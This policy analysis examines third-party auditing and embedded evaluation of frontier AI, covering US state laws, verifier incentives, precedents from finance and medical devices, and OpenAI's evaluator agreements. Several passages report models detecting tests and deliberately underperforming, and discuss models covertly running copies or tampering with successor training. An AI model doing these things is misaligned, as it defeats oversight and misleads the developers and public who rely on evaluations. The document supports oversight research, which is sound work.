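Illinois is the only one of the three states covered in Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that makes audits compulsory. Its law also has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. The coalition is enthusiastic, as expected from an advocacy group that contributed to the wording of the Illinois bill.

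California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives independent verification organisations (IVOs) official status without obliging anyone to use them. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating IVOs and develop procedures for suspending them, both by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity as possible grounds for suspension. IVOs can be businesses, non-profits or universities. Each must report annually on its methods and changes in its funding, but can redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why.

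Fathom proposed the bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The original version, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, its developer would have had a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, meaning a court would have assumed the developer was careful unless the injured person showed otherwise. A later version, described in a California State Assembly paper, would have set up a commission to publish both minimum standards and more demanding ones. The bill passed without the presumption or the commission.

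The final law leaves out two steps that a regulatory market needs. It does not require the agency to set a level of safety that models must reach. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same model without either breaking a rule. The law also does not require the agency to recheck any of the IVOs' work.

It is also slow. If the time horizons METR measures keep growing at their present rate, they will increase about twentyfold between the governor's signature and the 2028 deadline. After that, though, the agency must review its criteria regularly and revise them as the technology changes.

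Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a public registry with standards for auditors' independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The Transparency Coalition says unregistered auditors may not offer or carry out AI audits. Designation under SB 813 is therefore a voluntary addition to compulsory registration.

Virginia has gone no further than a study. A bill described in VPAP's *SB384* (2026) would have created state licences for IVOs, but legislators instead asked their technology commission whether this was feasible. Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) lists what the commission had to consider, including whether anyone can measure the risks and what other states do. Its report was due on 1 November 2026, with a budget of $25,000. Whatever it recommends, Virginia can't license verifiers until the legislature passes another law. That could happen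 soon, since Kutner's *Delegate* (2026) reports that Cliff Hayes, the delegate who chairs the commission, expects the state to regulate AI in 2027.

Illinois has created demand for auditors and California is creating a way to recognise them. Companies that signed the White House accord have also promised to use an external auditor. But the supply of auditors is weak. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. A market with few competent auditors may not have much useful competition.

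### Making leniency unprofitable

Suppose that passing a doubtful model earns a verifier an extra $2 million, because the grateful developer gives it more work. Government rechecks a fraction *p* of all cases and imposes a penalty *F* whenever it finds that the verifier was too lenient. On average, leniency then costs the verifier *p* × *F*, so it stops paying when

*F* > $2 million / *p*

If government rechecks 10% of cases, the penalty must exceed $20 million. At 50%, it need only exceed $4 million.

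These figures are minimums because they assume that a recheck always detects leniency. If rechecks catch it only half the time, the required penalties double to $40 million and $8 million.

A fine deters a verifier only up to the amount it can pay. For a young non-profit with $5 million in the bank, a $20 million fine is no more of a deterrent than a $5 million one. Losing its licence would hurt too, but only by as much as the licence was worth. If $5 million is the most it can lose, government has to recheck more than 40% of its cases, even if the rechecks are perfect. Small verifiers therefore need more checking than large ones, which is awkward for anyone hoping specialised non-profits will fill this market.

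Nobody could repeat half of all company audits, but there are far fewer frontier models to recheck. If verifiers assessed twenty a year, a 50% rate would mean ten rechecks, each needing skilled staff and a lot of computing power. Britain's AI Security Institute could probably manage that, but CAISI would struggle on its much smaller budget.

Paying verifiers a bounty for each unsafe AI model they catch may not keep them vigilant. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, examines such bounties using a mathematical model in which developers and regulators copy whatever strategies have been doing well. Developers learned to behave when regulators were vigilant, which left the regulators with nothing to catch and so no reward for staying vigilant. It worked better to pay regulators steadily and withhold the money when they missed unsafe behaviour they should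 have caught. The model is simplified, but the result supports penalising verifiers for failures, which government can only do if it rechecks the verifiers' work.

### Europe's notified bodies and the PIP implants

Europe has used competing private verifiers for medical devices since the 1990s. The maker of a riskier device chooses a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to assess products. Once that body issues a certificate, the maker can sell the device throughout the EU.

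The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants under this system. TÜV Rheinland, a large German notified body, approved its quality controls from 1997. PIP secretly filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, and its staff hid the evidence before each scheduled inspection. Surgeons noticed that too many implants were rupturing, and in March 2010 French officials inspected the factory and uncovered the fraud. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

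An American inspector had visited the factory in 2000 and found serious failings in how PIP made a different type of implant, filled with salt water. The US regulator sent the company a warning letter, but PIP kept its European certificate for another ten years.

PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, and nothing shows that the inspectors were lenient to keep a client. But the rules required little of them. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. Delivery records would have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold.

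A 2012 investigation provides better evidence of competition on leniency. Reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a company and a hip implant, basing the implant on a design that makers had withdrawn because it shed metal into patients' bodies. They approached several notified bodies and found at least one that was ready to approve the implant.

The EU tightened the system from 2013. Notified bodies now have to make unannounced visits, and officials from the Commission and other member states help assess the bodies. But many notified bodies gave up or lost their designations, and those that remained couldn't process applications fast enough. In 2023 the EU had to give makers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates. AI legislators should expect the same trade-off. If licences are hard to get, the few verifiers that qualify will have long queues, and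 a regulator will be reluctant to suspend any of them.

### Who checks the verifiers

American accountancy firms used to review one another. Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, collapsed in December 2001. Within weeks Deloitte finished a review of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and approved its quality controls. The next year Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its rules and budget.

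Every year, the board inspects each firm that audits more than a hundred listed companies. It inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of the firm's recent audits, mostly the riskier ones, and read the working papers to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. The board publishes the failings it finds in these audits. It also examines the firm's internal quality controls, but keeps its criticisms of them private if the firm fixes the problems within twelve months. It can fine firms, ban individuals or cancel a firm's registration, which stops the firm from auditing listed companies. Its largest fine was $25 million, in 2024, for KPMG's Dutch firm, where hundreds of staff had cheated in internal exams.

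Inspectors found that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The inspectors deliberately look for difficult audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and missing evidence doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting researcher, made a more useful comparison in a 2016 study. Some foreign governments let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory and others refused. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries differ in other ways, but this is decent evidence that auditors work harder when somebody may check the result.

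The inspections also have to be unpredictable. Between 2015 and 2017, a board employee and former board staff whom KPMG had hired gave senior people at the firm confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG reviewed some of those audits again before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it paid $50 million to settle the case. In the earlier formula, a verifier with the list knows that *p* is zero for every case not on it.

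The PCAOB's position has become less secure. In 2025 the House voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC, but the proposal was dropped from the budget bill in the Senate. Its chair left that July at the SEC's request. Being a non-profit created by statute has protected it from the firms it inspects, but only partly from politicians.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The PCAOB's history suggests that this body would need the right to see a verifier's working papers and question the developer. It would also need a way to rerun some tests on the same version of the model, which the developer would have to keep available. California plans to accredit verifiers based on their qualifications and annual reports, which resembles the oversight of financial auditors before Enron. SAFA also intends to accredit auditors, but its founders are the companies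 those auditors would examine, so it should not judge the auditors' work.

### Checking the right things

Even a strict verifier achieves little if the law requires it to check the wrong things. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says the law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

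The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. In 2024 researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published an audit. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the others were breaking the law or had decided that it didn't apply to them. Enforcement was also weak. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

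The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed schemes could miss the most important ways risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. A good scheme therefore has to meet three conditions. The law, not the developer, should determine which systems need an assessment, and for frontier AI these should include models that a company uses only internally. Verifiers should examine the harms that matter most to the public, including ones that are hard to test for. A certificate should never give the company more benefit than the verifier's checks justify.

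The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, or to predict how people will use a system. So a certificate should state exactly what the verifier tested and how confident it is in the results. For example, it should say "This model did not help novices make these five pathogens in our trials", which another team can check, rather than "This model is safe", which they can't.

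### How much legal protection to give

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal liability if the company meets certain conditions. California's original presumption of reasonable care would have been a fairly strong safe harbour.

SB 813 as enacted offers much less. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's check of the system against a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. American courts already treat compliance with safety rules in roughly this way, so a developer gains little. An audit may even hurt the developer, because it produces a written list of weaknesses, and an injured person's lawyer could use any that the company had ignored. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary and flexible, but a careful company lawyer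 might well advise against taking part.

Supporters of safe harbours can therefore argue that a voluntary scheme needs a real reward. One precedent is an Ohio law that, since 2018, has given companies a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if they can prove that their cybersecurity followed a recognised framework, such as the one NIST publishes. Supporters also say that negligence law is too vague to guide developers, who can't know in advance what a jury will consider reasonable.

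The most obvious objection is that injured people could go without compensation. A rebuttable presumption doesn't stop them from suing, but to overcome it they need evidence of carelessness from the developer's own files. A statute could reduce the problem by giving claimants the verifier's full report once a lawsuit begins.

A certificate can also go out of date. Developers update models, add tools and find new uses for them, so a verifier's tests in January may reveal little about the product in June. The usual proposal is to make protection lapse after a fixed period or a significant change. That would work if the law defined a significant change and required the developer to report one.

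The strongest objection is that safe harbours make leniency more valuable to developers. If a certificate saves a developer $50 million in expected damages, the developer can afford to reward a lenient verifier generously. With a 10% recheck rate, every extra $1 million that the verifier gains from leniency requires another $10 million in penalties to deter it. More legal protection therefore requires more rechecking, which no American state has yet set up.

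Courts have previously linked protection from lawsuits to the depth of official review. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that people injured by a medical device generally can't sue under state law if federal officials had approved the device through their most demanding process, which took about 1,200 hours of review per device. In 1996 the court had refused the same protection to devices reviewed through a quicker process, which took about 20 hours.

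For AI, this suggests that California was right to drop the presumption for now. Once an agency has set clear outcomes and has a record of rechecking verifiers' work, a legislature could offer a narrow presumption. It should cover only the risks the verifier tested, and a developer that withheld information should lose it. Until then, legislators who want more audits would do better to require them, as Illinois does, because a company doesn't need a reward for an audit it can't refuse.

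### Accepting another jurisdiction's verification

A developer that sells worldwide could face separate audits in Illinois, California, the EU and the UK. Duplicate audits waste money and, more seriously, the time of the few people able to do them. Hadfield and Clark expected private regulators to reduce this duplication by holding licences from several governments. Under SB 813, California's agency must also let companies reuse audits done for similar requirements where practicable, so an Illinois audit might count in California.

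But if every jurisdiction accepts every other's certificates, developers will go wherever verification is easiest. A single certificate let PIP sell throughout Europe, and the French authorities had to uncover the fraud at a company that a German body had approved.

Medical regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Japan run a joint programme in which all five can use the report from a single audit of a manufacturer's factory. Each regulator still decides for itself whether to allow the product. AI regulators could similarly share test results while making their own decisions about acceptable risk. Britain and the United States might reasonably tolerate different levels of risk, but neither would need to repeat a well-run test of whether a model can hack into a bank.

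Any such agreement should let each government inspect the foreign verifier's work. For more than a decade, China stopped the PCAOB from inspecting auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, while investors in New York relied on those auditors' opinions. China allowed inspections in 2022, after Congress threatened to ban companies whose auditors could not be inspected from American exchanges. In the first inspections, the PCAOB examined eight audits by two large firms and found serious deficiencies in seven.

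## Getting evaluators inside the companies

TÜV Rheinland's inspectors missed the fraud at PIP partly because they saw what the company had prepared for their visits. Most outside evaluators of frontier AI see even less. A developer lets them send requests to a nearly finished model over the internet, usually shortly before release, and they report how it responds. They don't see how the company trained the model or what its own staff already use it for.

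### What testing a finished model misses

According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a model that works against its developers might do so while only their staff are using it, by running unauthorised copies of itself or tampering with its successor's training. Testing the model at launch would be too late to prevent either.

Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures. Suppose two developers use the same model to write code for their own staff. The first lets it change live systems unsupervised, while the second limits what it can access and has someone read every warning. The model would get the same test results at both companies, but the first faces far more risk.

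Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. When Apollo Research examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it found strong signs that the model could tell when it was being evaluated, and evidence that it deliberately underperformed. Evaluators inside a company can partly avoid this problem by reading records of models doing real work, which looks less like a test.

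Tests before release are still useful. SecureBio's virology questions work well from outside the company, because the concern is how much a customer could learn from the model.

### How much an audit can promise

"Audit" can mean anything from a week of remote testing to a search of the company's records. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

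| Level | Access and scope | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information, mostly about one system | Much of what the company says | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, covering risks across the company | Less of what the company says | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Little | No |
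| AAL-4 | Enough to expose a company that is trying to deceive the auditor | Almost nothing | No |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. The two levels differ partly in what the auditor examines. A model can pass every test even if the company stores it so carelessly that thieves could copy it, and an auditor who looks only at the model would miss that.

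AAL-4 is much harder because the auditor would have to know, for instance, that the logs were complete and that the company wasn't running an undeclared model elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research and early trials of the upper two levels. This seems worth paying for, because rival governments would need something close to AAL-4 before either could rely on the other's promises about AI.

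Deeper access means showing outsiders more of a company's secrets. One solution is to let only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Another is to have an AI system summarise material that the company can't share at all. That would protect the secrets, but the auditors would have to trust the summary.

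### Findings that expire

An accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

Suppose an auditor concludes in January that a company's internal coding agent can't send data outside the company, assuming that the agent has no web browser. If an engineer gives it one in March, the finding lapses then. A one-year certificate would have let the company rely on the finding until the following January.

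Some parts of a company also need checking more often than others. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors periodically study slow-changing things, such as safety culture, in depth. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and automated checks would monitor settings and the model's behaviour for changes.

The rule is sound but hard to apply. If every update invalidated every finding, a developer that shipped weekly would never have a valid audit, so auditors must choose assumptions that affect the conclusion. Learning that an assumption has failed is harder still, because the company knows first and has little reason to announce it. An auditor who still works in the building is more likely to hear about the browser than one who left in January.

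### The move inside

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer over time, with close to an employee's access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice in AI to March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks examining part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The researcher found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about.

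In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that companies must pace the development of the most capable AI. He proposed embedding evaluators in the companies as a first step, because outsiders can't otherwise verify that developers follow the safety practices they announce, and said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to this. On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which commits their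 companies to very little.

Anthropic reached an agreement with METR in October, and in November METR published a report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development. The report alarmed others in the field, and some called for new regulation of the practice, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Legislators could hardly have debated such regulation if METR had shown its findings only to Anthropic.

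Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work at each developer continuously, rather than on short visits, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. At the present rate, METR's time horizons would grow by a factor of about 1.8 between quarterly reports, compared with about ten between the yearly audits that Illinois requires.

They also reverse the usual burden of justifying access. The evaluator would get whatever it asked for unless the developer gave it a specific reason for refusing.

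### What evaluators asked for

On 18 September more than a hundred people signed an open letter setting out minimum terms, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the developer, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
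3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are time-limited and protect only a few interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff. Data belonging to customers and other third parties can stay off limits.

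The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the heads of Transluce and AVERI. Some of the people making the demands therefore hope to do the work themselves. The demands are still reasonable, and the first one restricts evaluators as much as developers.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September, including time to fix problems before publication. That makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but it needs a deadline, or a company could delay an embarrassing report by making the repair slowly.

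### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside AI models as they work.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Two reports, after OpenAI requests redactions |
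| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | A report covering released models only |
| Goodfire | The insides of models during training | Lessons as the work progresses, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

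The agreements give the evaluators different amounts of freedom. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes Goodfire's role as closer to contract work for OpenAI. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

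Apollo's agreement is the most useful to follow in detail. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will test four claims, which OpenAI set out in its announcement:

1. Nothing in training gave models a reason to attempt subversion.
2. Even demanding tests and red teaming fail to provoke it.
3. No model has tried it while OpenAI's own staff were using the model.
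4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, that reasoning "would be detectable".

Subversion here means a model undermining the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors. Red teaming means trying hard to provoke bad behaviour.

Apollo needs to be on site to check some of these claims. It can't check the first without training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, or the third without records of what models did inside the company. OpenAI has promised access to selected models (including unreleased ones and versions saved during training), relevant training data, behaviour its monitors have flagged, and some researchers.

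OpenAI's wording is slightly weaker than Apollo's. Six weeks earlier, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) said developers should be able to claim that a model has no propensity for subversion, and that subversive reasoning "would be detected". A model that recognises tests might show no sign of subversion in any of them and still have the propensity, and reasoning can be detectable without anyone detecting it. Apollo could therefore confirm OpenAI's second and fourth claims without answering the questions it originally asked.

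Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rules on staff interviews are tighter. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

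There is a fair case for requiring confirmation, since an engineer talking over lunch can misremember, and OpenAI shouldn't have to answer for every rumour that gets published. But an engineer who knows that something has gone wrong will be less willing to mention it if management has to join the conversation.

That worry is greater because OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the firings and the company's statements about them left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts as they used to. The writers have a stake in the dispute, but any OpenAI staff who believe them will be cautious with Apollo, whatever the agreement allows.

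### How the terms measure up

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in more detail than most such announcements, which makes it possible to compare OpenAI's agreements with the forum's five conditions:

| Forum's condition | What OpenAI's agreements provide | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control, but OpenAI approves which of its staff take part | Mostly, for Transluce |
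| Several organisations | Four, with different subjects | Yes |
| Transparency | Apollo and Transluce can describe their limits, but OpenAI can request redaction of any non-public information | Partly |
| No retaliation | Transluce can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Only partly, since a way to settle disputes is no shield against a lawsuit |
| Employee-level access | Selected models and records, with OpenAI deciding on each further request | No |

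Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Its staff have access to a handful of models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts of earlier training and test runs. They can ask for more, and will report publicly what OpenAI granted and refused.

The worst term in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Internal use was the main reason for letting evaluators in, yet the public will see results only for released models. The unredacted findings go to the board committee, so someone outside management will see them. OpenAI could improve the terms and still protect its commercial secrets by letting Transluce publish once the model is released, or after six months if it never is.

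The agreements fall clearly short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees learn what worries their colleagues partly by reading such messages. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

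OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. It also says the agreements fulfil its promises under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge, which went further. Mowshowitz is still glad the pilots are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to host them.

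Security is a better argument for limits, because every additional person with deep access could leak information. But working on site reduces that risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, vetting them, restricting what they can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. These controls let a developer show an evaluator more than it could safely send over the internet. Charnock and colleagues don't explain why an evaluator already in the building should have to avoid unapproved employees.

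The pilots probably belong between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. The evaluators see material that outsiders could rarely see before, but each studies a small part of the company, and OpenAI chooses much of what they see.

### Examiners who work at the bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has kept resident teams of examiners at the largest banks for decades. The law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. By contrast, Apollo and Transluce need OpenAI's permission to carry out evaluations inside the company.

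AI evaluators have an advantage over bank examiners in being freer to publish. Examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential, so investors and depositors don't read them. Transluce can say publicly that OpenAI turned down a request, whereas a bank examiner who met resistance would report it to superiors.

Even examiners with strong legal access can miss problems. In 2012 traders in JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office lost more than $6 billion on complex derivatives. About 110 federal examiners worked at the bank, but none in that office. A Senate inquiry later found that the bank had left the office's results out of several routine reports early that year, and that the examiners hadn't noticed.

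Resident examiners can also grow too close to the people they inspect. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim found that the supervisors deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. One supervisor told him that capture had set in within their first three weeks on the job.

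Four months at OpenAI is long enough for that, and perhaps too short for Apollo to understand how the company works. The continuous presence that Charnock and colleagues recommend would solve the second problem but make the first worse. A sensible compromise is to keep the programme permanent and rotate the evaluators, with some overlap so that newcomers don't start from nothing.

### Turning access into evidence

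Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that this access produces useful results. OpenAI's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, shows how hard that can be. Evaluators cannot fully prove the claim however much they read, though a single confirmed attempt would disprove it.

Suppose Apollo reads *n* randomly chosen records of internal sessions and finds no attempt. If a share *q* of all sessions contained one, the chance of missing every one of them would be (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the evidence leaves plausible:

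*q* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a review of 30,000 sessions finds no attempts, the true rate could still be about 1 in 10,000. If the company had run 10 million sessions, as many as 1,000 could contain an undetected attempt.

The calculation also assumes that Apollo would recognise every attempt it read, which is optimistic, especially if AI agents do most of the reading. And it works only if the sample is random, because Apollo would learn very little about the other sessions if OpenAI picked the 30,000.

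The most valuable permission for evaluators may be the right to draw a random sample from a complete log. A useful report would give the total number of sessions, how many the evaluators read, who chose them and which parts of the company the evaluation left out. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around specific claims that an evaluator can verify or falsify, and readers could use these details to judge how severe each test was.

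Nightingale's researchers think OpenAI's limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result. If that happens, Apollo's right to explain what it couldn't assess becomes the most important term in its agreement, because Apollo can report that the claim remains untested and name the records needed to test it.

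## Paying evaluators and protecting their independence

Apollo's right to tell the public what OpenAI withheld is worth most if Apollo can afford to annoy OpenAI. An evaluator that needs a company's next fee, or its next invitation, has a reason to word its findings gently. The White House accord does little about this, because it doesn't define independence or say who qualifies as an auditor, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. (Desai's firm sells accredited assessments, so stricter rules would probably bring it business.)

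### Who can cut off the money

| Who pays | Who can threaten the evaluator's income | What reduces the threat |
|---|---|---|
| The examined company | The company, by hiring someone else next time | Long contracts with fees fixed in advance |
| Philanthropy | A few large donors, some with stakes in AI companies | Many donors, long grants, published sources |
| Government, by grant or contract | Ministers and legislators | Budgets that last several years |
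| An industry levy | Whoever sets the rate, under pressure from the industry | A rate fixed in statute |
| Insurers | Insurers, if they stop covering the risk | Several insurers paying jointly |

In September 2026 Anthropic said it would pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. It conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture earns roughly $70 billion a year, so it can survive losing one client. But the two companies have been business partners since 2025, when Accenture began training about 30,000 of its staff on Anthropic's Claude models to sell services built on them. A report that damaged Claude's reputation would also hurt Accenture's sales of those services.

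Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on the definition. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it examines or depend on it financially, and Accenture probably meets that standard. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter also rules out evaluators that have other significant commercial business with the developer, which probably excludes Accenture.

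Philanthropic funding is less independent of AI companies than it looks, because much of it comes from people who got rich from AI. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of the organisation's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. Transluce took no money from the companies themselves. The policy counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. Someone who left Anthropic in May and donated Anthropic shares in June would not be included in the 32%, so the share of money that originated in AI companies may be higher.

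Governments have policies to protect, even if they don't have shares. A minister who has just announced a big investment by an AI company may not welcome a report that its model is unsafe. Contracting out the testing can put some distance between ministers and evaluators. In 2025, for example, the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, which lets outside specialists do the testing, although they still depend on winning further contracts.

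Insurers have paid for safety testing in other industries. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit that runs its own crash tests. In 2012 it introduced a harder test, in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier, and only three of the first eleven luxury cars tested performed acceptably. Insurers were happy to fund tests that exposed unsafe cars because they pay for the injuries. An AI insurer would have the same reason to fund testing for failures that cause frequent, moderate losses, such as a company's AI agent deleting a customer's files. It would have much less reason to fund testing for a catastrophe that would exceed its policy limits or bankrupt it. Some American insurers have also sought to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, which would remove their reason to pay for measuring those risks.

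### When bond issuers paid for their own ratings

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. For most of the twentieth century, investors paid for the grades by subscription. Around 1970, the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

The rating agencies didn't all start charging issuers at once, which allows an unusually clean comparison. Moody's started charging them for corporate bond ratings in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower grades on average. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its grades rose to match Moody's.

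The damage was much greater in the market for securities made from bundles of mortgages. A few investment banks created most of them and brought new ones to the rating agencies every month. A bank could show a deal to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. The US commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

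The agencies had also badly misjudged house prices, a mistake an honest analyst could have made. But there is some evidence that the commercial relationship mattered too. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two relevant studies. In one, of a single agency, the team that monitored securities after their sale judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the banks. In the other, the ratings of an agency paid by issuers differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

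Frontier AI resembles the mortgage market more than the ordinary bond market because it has only a few developers, and each could give an evaluator years of work.

In May 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would choose which agency rated each new mortgage security or similar product. The final law only told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea and act on it unless it found a better one. The commission published its study in 2012 and left the choice with the issuers.

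### The Gujarat experiment

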